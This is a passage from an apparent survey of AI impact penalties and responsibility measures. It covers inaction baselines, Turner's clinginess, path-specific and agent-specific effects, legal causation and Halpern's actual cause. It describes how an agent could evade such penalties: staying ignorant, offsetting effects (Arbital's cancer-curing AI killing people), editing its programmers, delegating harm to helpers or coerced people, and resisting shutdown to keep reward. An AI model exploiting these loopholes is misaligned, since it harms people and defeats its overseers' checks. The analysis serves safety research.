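The usual fix is to count only foreseeable effects. In *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, Armstrong says to estimate the probabilities in each world first and subtract afterward. For the agent making breakfast, each coast has a probability of 0.1 in both worlds, so the penalty is zero. For the agent steering the storm, the third coast goes from 0.1 to 1, so the penalty is 0.9. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar case in which an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of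 biscuits, and the voter's changed mood decides an election. The effect is large, but they think it should count as low impact because nobody could have predicted its direction.

Subtracting averages can never give a larger difference than averaging the differences, and the gap between the two lets an agent lower its penalty by knowing less. Suppose the agent starts a helper that will steer the hurricane to whichever coast best serves the helper's own goal, and the agent hasn't worked out which coast that is. Its forecast remains 0.1 for each coast, so its penalty is zero. If it had read the helper's program, the penalty would have been 0.9. Arbital raises the same worry about a poison released by someone who doesn't know whom it will hurt. That case is easier to fix because the expected number of deaths rises even if the victims' names are unknown, so a question about the total would detect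 the harm, whereas the helper's steering of the hurricane leaves the total unchanged.

A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post about a related penalty, worried that an agent would deliberately act through butterfly effects that are hard to model. An agent can aim such effects only if it can predict them, and a penalty that uses the same predictions will then count them. The danger is greatest when the agent plans with one model and computes its penalty with a weaker one, or when a helper makes the predictions. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent has a reason to tamper with its own model until its plans look harmless.

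Better forecasting brings back the original problem. An agent that could calculate which coast the storm will hit in each world would foresee that making breakfast changes the storm's path, and would be penalized for making it. Lindner and colleagues note that limiting the agent's foresight does not solve this problem, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects at all.

### Putting the world back

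An agent can also lower its penalty by pushing the world toward the inaction outcome. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it would have been, and another that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects, and said that a huge penalty over the whole world would likely produce an agent that exerts a great deal of power.

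One reply partly answers the nanotechnology case. The machines would not exist if the agent had done nothing, so they add to its penalty, and an agent penalized only for foreseeable effects has little reason to cancel unforeseeable ones. This reply does not answer the cancer case, because a falling death rate is foreseeable.

Simple agents already behave this way. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt that would carry it off the end and break it if the agent did nothing, and rewarded the agent for taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on differences in either direction, agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. None of the penalties with the stepwise baseline produced this behavior. An undiscounted penalty on losses alone didn't produce it either, because it did not penalize moving the vase and so the agent had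 nothing to offset.

Some offsetting is useful, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase indoors. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the risk to the vase when the door opens, and the penalty remains even if the agent closes the door. A penalty on the whole plan falls to zero once the door is shut and the vase is safe, which rightly gives the agent a reason to shut it. They suggest that agents should undo what was only a means to the task, such as the open door, but preserve the task's intended result, a distinction that no existing baseline makes.

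One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. In the file example, an agent whose job is to free disk space would lose reward if it started a second script to restore the files after the operator had looked. But Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make harmful side effects worthwhile. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

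### When people react to the result

People notice when an AI does something useful, and they respond. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the mere fact of an AI's success might influence AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the agent can foresee any of these effects, every useful action may have a large R. They describe a natural way to set μ, which is to start very high, where the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does some work. They warn that the agent could stay idle through a million safe reductions and become dangerous at the next one, and that there may be no safe setting in between.

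An obvious fix is to exempt the consequences of the finished task from the penalty, but this can also exempt the kind of helper that the penalty was meant to catch. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. Its designers want to exempt the owners' surprise, but if the AI uses self-replicating pink nanomachines as paint, their further spread is also a consequence of the cars being pink, so it is exempt too.

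How wide the gap is depends on what the designer exempts. Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting the AI's output message O. A backup device sends random messages when the AI is off, so that O has some chance of appearing in both worlds, and the penalty compares only worlds with the same O:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

They accept that this leaves the message itself unrestricted. If O is the command that starts our script, the script runs and deletes 1,000 files in both worlds, so the charge is zero.

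Their other version exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, or a random device picks if the AI is off, and the owners make an announcement if the chosen stock beats all the others. The penalty compares worlds with and without the AI in which they make the announcement. Without the AI this happens one time in a thousand, by luck, and such a world is otherwise ordinary. An AI that got the same result by taking over the exchange would therefore still incur a penalty for the takeover. The same approach would penalize the nanomachines if the cars had some real chance of turning pink by ordinary means. It offers little help with a task like curing cancer by next year, where success without the AI is so unlikely that nobody can say what else would be true in that world.

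Arbital similarly suggests exempting only the effects that most ways of doing the task would have. If an AI paints a car, the measure would ignore people noticing, but it would count the paint replicating itself, which few ways of painting a car would cause. This rule may be wrong, according to the article, because an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should release less radioactivity than is typical. The article proposes that even if no general rule works, the measure could still sort a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to the operators before the AI acts. A script's deletion of 1,000 files would then appear near the top of the list, and a person could decide whether deleting them was the purpose of the task.

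### Tests of whole-policy penalties

The nearest recent relative of the total-difference penalty comes from work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which they revised in 2025, penalize an agent for visiting different states from those that a trusted base policy visits. They use the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s taking action a:

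μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where the term in braces counts 1 if the agent is in s and takes a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which grows steeply when the agent spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes. If we sort states only by whether our 1,000 files are missing, and the share of time with missing files rises from 1% to 50%, the divergence is

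0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 24.3.

Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly compare the policies' actions instead. That comparison might register a single unusual command among thousands, much as the 10-file cap did. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, comparing states led to better performance on the true objective in every environment, while penalties on actions were hard to tune in some.

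These results support measuring outcomes over the whole policy, but the experiments didn't test this approach on agents with helpers. The environments were traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, language-model training and a gridworld. Traffic control comes closest, since a few autonomous cars influence many human drivers, but the cars don't create or instruct those drivers. The baseline is also a trusted policy that itself acts, so if that policy often starts clean-up scripts, the measure penalizes the agent little for their usual effects and mainly for unusual ones.

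Other recent work mostly judges one action at a time. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of agents' actions, says an action has a side effect if it changes the next state of designated external systems, such as databases and ledgers, compared with a null action, and the agent can't easily reverse the change. Under this definition, a command that starts a script might not qualify if the script deletes nothing until a later step. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished agents, for example by letting them use emulated tools that can do no damage.

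No one appears to have directly tested the total-difference penalty on agents that can start helpers. One practical obstacle is observing what the agents change. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the world, and advanced agents operate in places that nobody can observe completely. A helper on a server that the operator can't see may change a great deal without changing the measured distance from inaction.

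## The view that other agents' free choices should be exempt

A penalty on every difference from inaction also counts what people do in response to the agent. Suppose the agent frees disk space and sends the staff a report. One employee reads it and decides to delete 500 old files of her own. She would not have deleted them if the agent had done nothing, so the agent's penalty rises by 500. The agent can avoid this by withholding the report or by locking her out of the folder.

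In 2018, Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, called an agent "clingy" if it stops other people from having certain effects as well as avoiding those effects itself. A reader gave the example of an AI that cures cancer but keeps the cure secret because people who knew it would use it, and Turner agreed that this could happen. Another reader doubted that the penalty would lead an agent to freeze people in place, since freezing them would also be a large effect. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count freezing people as a large effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its effects.

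On the second view, the agent should therefore not answer for what other agents freely choose to do.

### Turner's three stages

Turner's model has two players, a machine and a human who can stand for everyone else. If the machine follows the plan M and the human the plan H, effects(H, M) is the set of everything that results, at once or later. In the simplest case each player chooses only once, so the human has no chance to react. The machine answers for

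effects(H, M) − effects(H, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing, and the minus sign removes every effect that would also have occurred without the machine. This is the inaction baseline again.

Next, both players choose repeatedly, in a world where earlier actions don't change what later actions can do. Suppose the human sees the machine press a button, and responds by pressing another button that breaks a vase. The formula above charges the machine for the vase, because the human would have left the second button alone if the machine had done nothing. Turner changes the comparison so that the human acts as if the machine had followed its plan, while the machine in fact does nothing:

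effects(H, M) − effects(H|M, ∅).

Here H|M is what the human would do after seeing the machine follow M. The human now breaks the vase in both worlds, so the machine bears no responsibility for it under this measure.

This works only if the human's action has the same effect in both worlds. In Turner's next example, the machine pushes a vase to the left and the human decides to break it, which is possible only because the vase has moved. In the comparison world, the human makes the same movements, but the vase is somewhere else and survives. The formula therefore penalizes the machine for the human's decision.

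For the general case, Turner goes through the machine's plan one step at a time. Let M[t] be the machine's plan cut off after t steps, with the machine doing nothing from then on, and let H[t] be the same for the human. We can write the effects that the machine's step t adds as

Cₜ = effects(H[t − 1], M[t]) − effects(H[t − 1], M[t − 1]).

The machine is responsible for every effect that appears both in one of these sets and in the actual outcome, effects(H, M). Both simulations leave out whatever the human does from step t on. When the machine pushes the vase, that step adds only "vase moved left", so the human's decision to break the vase does not add to what the machine is responsible for.

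The effect has to appear in the actual outcome because each simulation stops before the machine's plan is finished. Suppose the machine pushes a vase off a table and catches it one step later. A simulation that stops after the push ends with a broken vase, although no vase actually breaks. Turner also requires the effect to match one that occurs at the same time step in the actual outcome. This makes it hard for a machine to hide the harm it causes among harm that would have happened anyway. If a large asteroid is about to strike the Earth, a machine that causes another impact avoids responsibility only if its impact happens at the same moment as the asteroid's, in the same way and to the same objects.

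Delayed effects count as well, because the simulations continue after the machine stops. If the machine puts a vase on a conveyor belt, it is held responsible when the vase breaks several steps later. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people in the world. The construction assumes that the machine can predict everything perfectly, including what people would do, and that someone has identified all the agents. Turner thought identifying them reliably would be difficult but saw no way to avoid it.

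In the file example, the charge depends on whether the script is on that list of agents. At step 1 our agent starts the script, and at step 2 the script deletes 1,000 files. If the script counts as an ordinary part of the world, like the conveyor belt, the simulation of step 1 includes the deletions, and the charge is 1,000. If the script is on the list, the simulation leaves out everything the script does from step 1 on, and the charge for the files is zero.

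### Getting people to do the work

Turner saw that his construction could fail even if the only other agents are people. If the machine is never held responsible for what people do, it can avoid all responsibility by making them do its work. It might threaten them with something terrible or coerce them more directly. The exemption therefore assumes that nobody can corrupt the people it covers.

He did not regard this as a mistake in the formula. He thought a measure that holds the machine responsible for everything gives it a reason to take away people's freedom, while one that exempts people's choices gives it a reason to exploit them. He asked how to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from a machine that does something after which a person decides to break one, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. By the end of the work he was less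 hopeful that a concise solution exists, though he had not worked on the problem for long.

### The law on intervening choices

Courts have faced the same problem. They commonly apply the but-for test first and then decide whether the act and the harm are connected closely enough to hold the defendant responsible. Another person's choice may break the connection at that second stage. According to *The Doctrine of Causation*, the House of Lords established in R v Kennedy that free, deliberate and informed conduct by the victim or a third party starts a new chain of causation. The defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin, and the man who died had injected himself.

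The result depends on how free the choice was. *The Doctrine of Causation* also discusses a defendant who supplied whisky to a victim, who drank it and died. The Court of Appeal applied *Kennedy*, considered whether the victim had drunk voluntarily, and decided that the chain of causation was unbroken.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known defense of this approach in *Causation in the Law*. They held that people's commonsense judgments about causes rest on two principles, abnormality and choice. The legal scholar Andrew Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, uses experimental psychology to argue that both principles are well founded. Such experiments are evidence of how people judge causes, but not of whether the same judgments would make a good limit on an AI agent, which can choose its helpers with the limit in mind.

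The law has another rule for people who act through others. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employee acted freely and knowingly. This gives the victim someone able to pay, and it gives the employer a reason to choose and supervise employees carefully. The rule is compatible with treating the employee as the cause of the harm, as the intervening-act rule does, because it concerns who has to answer for the harm rather than who caused it.

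An AI agent that hands work to a helper is more like the employer than the man with the syringe. But suppose we apply the intervening-act rule anyway. The agent asks a language model to make room on the disk, and the model reads the list of files, compares their ages and sizes, and deletes 1,000 of them. Whether the model acted freely is debatable, but it acted deliberately and with full information in any sense an operator could check. If that is enough to start a new causal chain, the agent's charge falls from 1,000 to zero. The rule therefore fails the handing-over test and is not decomposition-resistant.

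The exemption also grows with the helper's ability. A fixed script makes no choices, so the agent is responsible for everything the script deletes. A more capable helper is better informed and deliberates more, so its choices more reliably break the causal chain between the agent and the outcome. Under this rule, an agent can best avoid responsibility by giving a capable helper a vague goal and all the facts, which is probably the most dangerous way to delegate.

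A defender of the exemption could reply that the files still count against the helper's own limit. But separate allowances add up, as they did for the twenty subagents, and an agent that writes its own helpers may leave out the limit, as a quantilizer might.

### Taking away the benefit

Turner's exemption removes only the penalty, so a machine that gets a person to do its work still receives the reward for the finished work. Another line of research removes that reward, using what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called path-specific effects, the part of an effect that travels along chosen routes in a causal graph.

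Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this idea to systems that could gain reward by manipulating people. A recommender rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users' tastes more predictable. They call such tastes "delicate", meaning it is hard to write down what we want for them and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. They train the agent to maximize only those of its effects on the reward that do not pass through the delicate part of the world, here the users' tastes.

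Let a be the set of posts the recommender is considering, ā a default set, Z(ā) the opinions users would have after seeing the default set, and R the number of clicks. For a single choice, the objective is

E[R(a, Z(ā))] − E[R(ā, Z(ā))].

Suppose the default posts would get 100 clicks. A more provocative set would get 105 if users' opinions stayed the same, and 130 if it changed them. An ordinary recommender gains 30 clicks by showing the provocative set. A recommender with the path-specific objective gains 5, because its gain is calculated using the opinions users would have had after seeing the default posts.

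*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows how to find the causal paths that need to be removed. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the causal graph contains a path of arrows from its decision through that variable to its reward. In a similar example, designers reward a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. The recommender then gains nothing by changing users' opinions, but it still has an incentive to show them what they want to see.

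This partly resolves Turner's trade-off. If an agent gains nothing from how people respond to it, it has no reason to threaten them into doing its work, and designers can more safely leave people's choices out of the penalty. The agent may still affect people by accident, however. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their approach is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but describe proving stability as an open challenge.

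The method removes too much when the helpers are software. If our agent earns reward for freeing disk space and the designers cut the route through its script, the space the script frees no longer counts, so the agent has no reason to start it. That prevents the loss of the 1,000 files, but it also stops the agent from using any helper. People who run programming agents with twenty subagents want the subagents to do the work. The designers can instead cut only the route through people, provided that they can tell people from helpers.

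### Measuring what passes through other agents

Exempting other agents' choices requires measuring how much of an effect passes through them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) provides such a measure. Its main example is a hospital where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician may override it. The AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient does badly. The patient would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E, but that may not make E the better choice. The patient might have recovered only because the clinician would have found E so odd that she overrode it and chose something else.

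To separate these possibilities, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

- In the alternative world, the AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- In the actual world, the AI recommends C, and everything happens as it did.
- In the mixed world, the AI recommends C and all its later actions are those it actually took, but the clinician does what she would have done in the alternative world.

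The clinician-specific effect is the probability of recovery in the mixed world minus the probability in the actual world. In general, with N for the chosen set of other agents and y for the outcome,

effect through N = P(y in the mixed world) − P(y in the actual world).

Suppose C never works, and the clinician would have replaced E with a treatment that works 80% of the time. Recommending E would have raised the chance of recovery by 0.8. In the mixed world the clinician also gives that same treatment, so the clinician-specific effect is 0.8 as well, and subtracting it leaves the AI responsible for none of the effect. Now suppose instead that the clinician accepts every recommendation and E itself works 80% of the time. In the mixed world she accepts C and the patient does not recover, so the clinician-specific effect is zero and the AI is responsible for the whole 0.8.

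Pearl's path-specific effects can't express this quantity, because they compare only two worlds. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. One version of the path-specific effect blocks the route from the treatment to the patient's condition, so it is always zero for this clinician, even though a different treatment could have changed whether she took over. If we leave that route open, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

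Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in two simulations. In the first, called Graph, six agents move across a network and succeed if two of them end up at each of three final points. In 500 failed runs, they found 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. Because they knew the true causal model, they could check their estimates against the correct values. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed probabilities of agents acting at random were off by up to 0.05, but a wrong assumption about how chance enters the model could cause large errors.

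In the second simulation, Sepsis, the AI chooses among eight treatments, and treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital sooner. The parameter μ sets how much the clinician trusts the AI. From 100 failed treatments at each level of trust, Triantafyllou and colleagues selected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At μ = 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of their benefit would have come from what the clinician did next. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's choice, though the path-specific version stayed above zero even then.

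These results show that the measure tracks influence sensibly when we know who influences whom. We can learn little from them about free choice, since the clinician was itself a program. The subtraction also treats all influence alike. If an AI has learned which recommendations provoke which overrides, and uses this to steer the clinician toward a harmful treatment, the subtraction doesn't count the harm against the AI because it passes through the clinician.

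### Dividing a total effect

Assigning responsibility fully also requires knowing how much each agent contributed, but the agents' separate effects don't add up to their combined effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation. The sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the effect through both together by up to 95%. Subtracting the separate effects one after another could therefore remove far too much or too little.

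Their solution begins with an exact identity:

total effect = effect through all agents' later actions − reverse state-specific effect.

The last term measures what would change if everyone responded as they would to the alternative action, but the action itself did not affect the state of the world. The Shapley value then divides the effect that passes through the agents among them, giving each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could be added. Turner had guessed in 2018 that a better version of his framework might need something like the Shapley value.

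In one simulated case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of surviving if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Later choices by the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of that effect, and changes in the patient's condition account for the other 54.4%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might not be expected to predict its responses. She would then receive 73.5% of the blame for her decision, and the other 26.5% would correspond to the part of the effect that passes through the AI.

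Another of their experiments more closely resembles an agent with helpers. A language model, the planner, instructs two robots that deliver objects in a gridworld. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The Shapley division nevertheless attributed none of the effect to the planner, and attributed all of the part that passed through agents to the robot. The planner could not change the world directly, so its new instruction had an effect only through the robot's movements. This division is reasonable for finding out whose movements changed the result, but it is a poor basis for limiting an agent that acts only by giving instructions, because such an agent could receive a share of zero however much depended on its instructions.

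All of these calculations can separate the routes, but they take the set of agents as an input, so someone must first decide who is a helper and who is free. In the file example, the actual world has the agent starting the script and the files disappearing. In the alternative world, the agent does nothing, the script doesn't run, and the files survive. If we list the script as an agent, we also need the mixed world, where our agent starts the script but the script stays idle, so the files survive there too. The script-specific effect is therefore the entire loss, and subtracting it reduces the agent's charge to zero. If we don't list the script, we subtract nothing and the charge is 1,000. Turner's formula gave the same two answers.

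### Who counts as free

The table applies four possible criteria to four ways our agent might get the files deleted, assuming it foresees the result each time. "Yes" means the agent is held responsible for the deletions.

| The agent answers for a choice if it | A script it can no longer stop | Another company's AI model, following its instructions | A person it lied to | A person who acts on its accurate report |
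|---|---|---|---|---|
| can still override whoever is choosing | No | Yes, if it can cancel the job | No | No |
| foresaw the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| created whoever is choosing | Yes | No | No | No |
| used threats, lies or authority | Unclear | Yes, if the model has to obey | Yes | No |

To protect people's freedom without opening a loophole, a criterion should give "yes" in the first three cases and "no" in the last, but none of the criteria gives all four results.

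Control is the worst test, because an agent can give it up, as Armstrong's robot did with its helper. The assembly line that nobody can stop would count as free, while the one with a stop signal would not. Testing for control at the moment of launch instead would cover both the script and the assembly line. But the agent might then argue that an operator was watching the whole time and could have stopped the script. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) states the legal principle that a failure to prevent a harm can be one of its causes but can't relieve another agent of causal responsibility for it. An operator who fails to press the stop button may share responsibility, but the agent's charge remains 1,000.

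A test of knowledge handles vague instructions well, because an agent that foresees what its helper will do is responsible for it, however the agent phrased the request. But the test can hold an agent responsible for too little or too much. An agent can avoid finding out what its helper is likely to do, so the designers would have to specify what it should have found out. A very good forecaster, on the other hand, foresees nearly everything, including that an employee will read an accurate report and delete her own files. Penalizing the agent for all of that brings clinginess back. Turner made a similar point about a forest fire. He doubted that someone with complete knowledge would be less responsible for a fire that started through a long chain of other people's decisions than for one he lit himself.

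Whether the agent created the helper is easier to check. This test covers scripts, subagents and whatever those subagents start in turn, and the agent can't escape it by giving up control. It misses helpers that already existed, such as the trading agent in the bank example, which the advisory agent did not create. For people, creation is plainly the wrong test. A commenter on Armstrong's work asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and observed that the answer depends partly on Carl's age. Children eventually become responsible for themselves, which a rule based on creation would never allow, though this objection hardly matters for a deletion script.

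Coercion is the test closest to legal thinking. Hart and Honoré hold that someone who gets another person to commit a crime can reasonably be said to cause it only if he used threats, lies or authority. They say that a person who takes a bribe or follows disinterested advice acts in consequence of the other's conduct, which they treat as a different kind of causal connection. The test covers Turner's gunpoint case and most AI helpers, as long as "authority" includes an agent's position over subagents that follow its instructions. But it leaves out bribery, so an agent with a budget could pay a stranger to delete the files and not be held responsible. It also leaves out manipulation without false statements, such as showing someone only the facts that will make her angry.

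A combination of tests does better than any single one. The exemption was meant to keep an agent from controlling people, and nobody loses freedom when an agent tightly controls its own scripts and subagents. So the agent could be held responsible for everything done by software it starts or instructs, however sophisticated that software's choices are, and for what people do when it has threatened, deceived, commanded or paid them. It would not be responsible for what people do after it gives them an honest report. Under these rules, all 1,000 deletions count against our agent whether it uses a script, a language model or a hired stranger.

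It is hard to decide whether to exempt the choices of software that belongs to someone else. If our agent asks a customer's AI assistant for a file and the assistant decides to delete it, the assistant may be doing what the customer wants. If our agent has to answer for every such decision, it has a reason to interfere with the assistant, and through it with the customer.

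## The view that actual causation and degrees of responsibility should decide

When something goes wrong, courts and ordinary people usually ask who caused it. The third view limits an agent on the same basis, by counting against it each outcome it actually caused, weighted by the agent's degree of responsibility for that outcome.

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event. Halpern's example is that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. An operator needs to know about particular cases, such as whether this command led to the loss of these files.

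The main argument for this view is that comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can leave nobody responsible for a loss. In the standby case, the standby would have deleted the files if the agent had not been there, so the agent made no difference. The standby never ran, so its owner made no difference either. A penalty based on such differences would therefore fall on nobody, even though a thousand files are missing and it is clear which program deleted them.

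The but-for test has the same gap outside computing. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her, and if her score had been better, it would have refused her without looking. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, yet the bank plainly refused her because she is a woman. We get that answer if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, because a man who hadn't failed one would have got the loan.

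### Halpern's three conditions

Halpern's 2015 definition uses structural equations like those in the file example. Let X be one or more variables, x the values they actually had, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if

1. X = x and φ both happened;
2. there is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at the values it actually had and change X to some other value x′, φ does not happen;
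3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables in W, held at their actual values w, are the contingency. In symbols, the second condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] not φ.

If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single but-for cause is also an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) sums up an actual cause as a but-for cause conditional on some true fact.

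Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, let W, the variables held fixed, take values they never had, and needed an extra condition to rule out unwanted causes. In one example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the loading would have made a difference if B had shot and C had not. Under the 2015 version, we can't suppose that B shot, so A's loading is not a cause.

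Halpern and Pass use a loan decision to defend holding facts fixed, which may look like a trick for getting the desired answer. In their example, gender affects the decision through the applicant's salary and through the lender's belief about who repays. Someone might think it legitimate for a lender to consider salary but not that belief. To see only the effect through salary, we change the applicant's gender and hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value. The definition also doesn't depend on the notation of interventions. In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that an equivalent definition exists in the style of the philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed counterfactuals by comparing how similar possible worlds are to the actual one.

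### The standby case worked through

In the standby version of the file example, the agent started its helper (A = 1), which ran (H = 1) and deleted the files (D = 1). Someone else's process was on standby (S = 1) but didn't run (R = 0), because it runs only if the helper hasn't already deleted the files. The table shows the test results for the agent's command and the standby's readiness.

| What we change | What we hold at its actual value | H | R | D |
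|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A to 0 | R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S to 0 | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S to 0 | R = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the but-for test, which the agent's command fails. In the second row, we hold the standby idle, as it actually was, and the files survive, so the agent's command is an actual cause of the loss. The standby's readiness is not an actual cause, because the agent's helper deletes the files whatever we do to S.

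If we charge the agent in full for whatever it actually caused, the charge is 1,000, the same as without the standby. The charge doesn't depend on who owns the standby, so the agent can't avoid it by setting one up itself. It also can't avoid the charge by using a chain of helpers that each start the next, since the but-for test already covers that case.

The definition has no exemption for other people's choices. The agent's accurate report is a but-for cause, and therefore an actual cause, of the employee deleting 500 of her own files. The agent that makes breakfast is also an actual cause of a hurricane striking one coast rather than another. Someone who wants to avoid the clinginess described earlier has to add an exemption, which requires the difficult step of deciding who counts as free.

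### Results that depend on the choice of variables

The calculation works because the model has separate variables for whether each process ran. Suppose the operator knows only that both parties had a process ready and that the files are gone. The model is then D := A or S. It has no variable for whether the standby ran, so the standby's idleness can't be held fixed. Neither A nor S alone is a cause, but the two together are, so each is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

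The same happens if both processes really do delete the files at the same moment. Halpern illustrates this kind of overdetermination with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. Suppose we add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", which is false. If we hold it at false and remove the lightning, the fire doesn't happen, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because the choice of variables reflects what the modeler cares about. It is a weakness when the definition is used to limit an agent, because whoever designs the log may decide who is charged.

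Another of Halpern's cases, from the philosopher Ned Hall, is harder to dismiss. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Suppose somebody else has ordered the deletion of our 1,000 files, and our agent only chooses which of two servers will run the job. It chooses server 2. If one variable records which server ran the job, the agent's choice is not a cause of the loss. But if each server has its own variable, we can undo the agent's choice while holding fixed that server 1 did nothing. Then neither server runs the job and the files survive, so the agent counts as a cause of all 1,000 deletions.

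If we use two variables for the servers, this case has the same structure as the standby case. In both, one process deletes the files, a second would have deleted them if the first had not, and we hold the second idle. Yet most people would say that the agent caused the loss when it started its own script, but not when it picked a server.

Halpern's remedy is to use a possible world as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world where the switch points left but the train doesn't take the left-hand track is less normal than that, so the engineer's flip no longer counts as a cause.

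But in the standby case we also rely on an odd world, in which a ready process finds the files still there and does nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, concede that the matching world in the rock-throwing example may be unreasonable, because Billy's aim is perfect but he has to miss. If we exclude the idle standby as unreasonable too, the agent's command is only part of a cause, jointly with the standby's readiness. A designer who wants to hold the agent responsible for its script but not for picking a server therefore needs a ranking of worlds that treats the two cases differently, and the equations don't provide one.

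### Why causal links can't simply be chained

Causation isn't transitive under Halpern's definition. If an agent caused a helper to run and the helper caused harm, it doesn't follow that the agent caused the harm. An auditor therefore can't establish that the agent caused the harm by judging each handover separately.

The standard counterexample, which *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) credits to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, has a boulder rolling toward a hiker. The hiker sees it, dodges and survives. The boulder caused the dodge, and the dodge caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. With B for the boulder, G for the dodge and V for survival,

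G := B
V := G or not B.

If we remove the boulder, the hiker survives whether or not we hold the dodge fixed.

The boulder affects the hiker in two ways, by threatening him and by warning him. A helper that only follows orders is a simpler case. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the results of database queries, shows that under its definition of cause, causation is transitive if the first event can affect the last only through the one in between. This result applies to an agent whose command affects the files only by starting a script.

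Under Halpern's definition, the first event in even that kind of chain may not cause the last if the helper has more than two options. Suppose a helper is going to delete the files by one method, and our agent tells it to use another. The instruction caused the helper to use the second method, and using that method, instead of doing nothing, caused the loss. But the instruction did not cause the loss, because the helper would have deleted the files anyway. The auditor therefore has to test directly whether the agent's action caused the final outcome.

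*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which describes a small programming language for causal diagrams, labels some events as actions and stops tracing causes backward when it reaches one. This blocks the boulder inference, because the hiker's dodge is an action and the search stops there before reaching the boulder. It also opens a large loophole for helpers. If the helper's deletion counts as an action, the search stops at the helper and never reaches the agent that started the helper. This is the intervening-choice rule again, and it fails the handing-over test in the same way.

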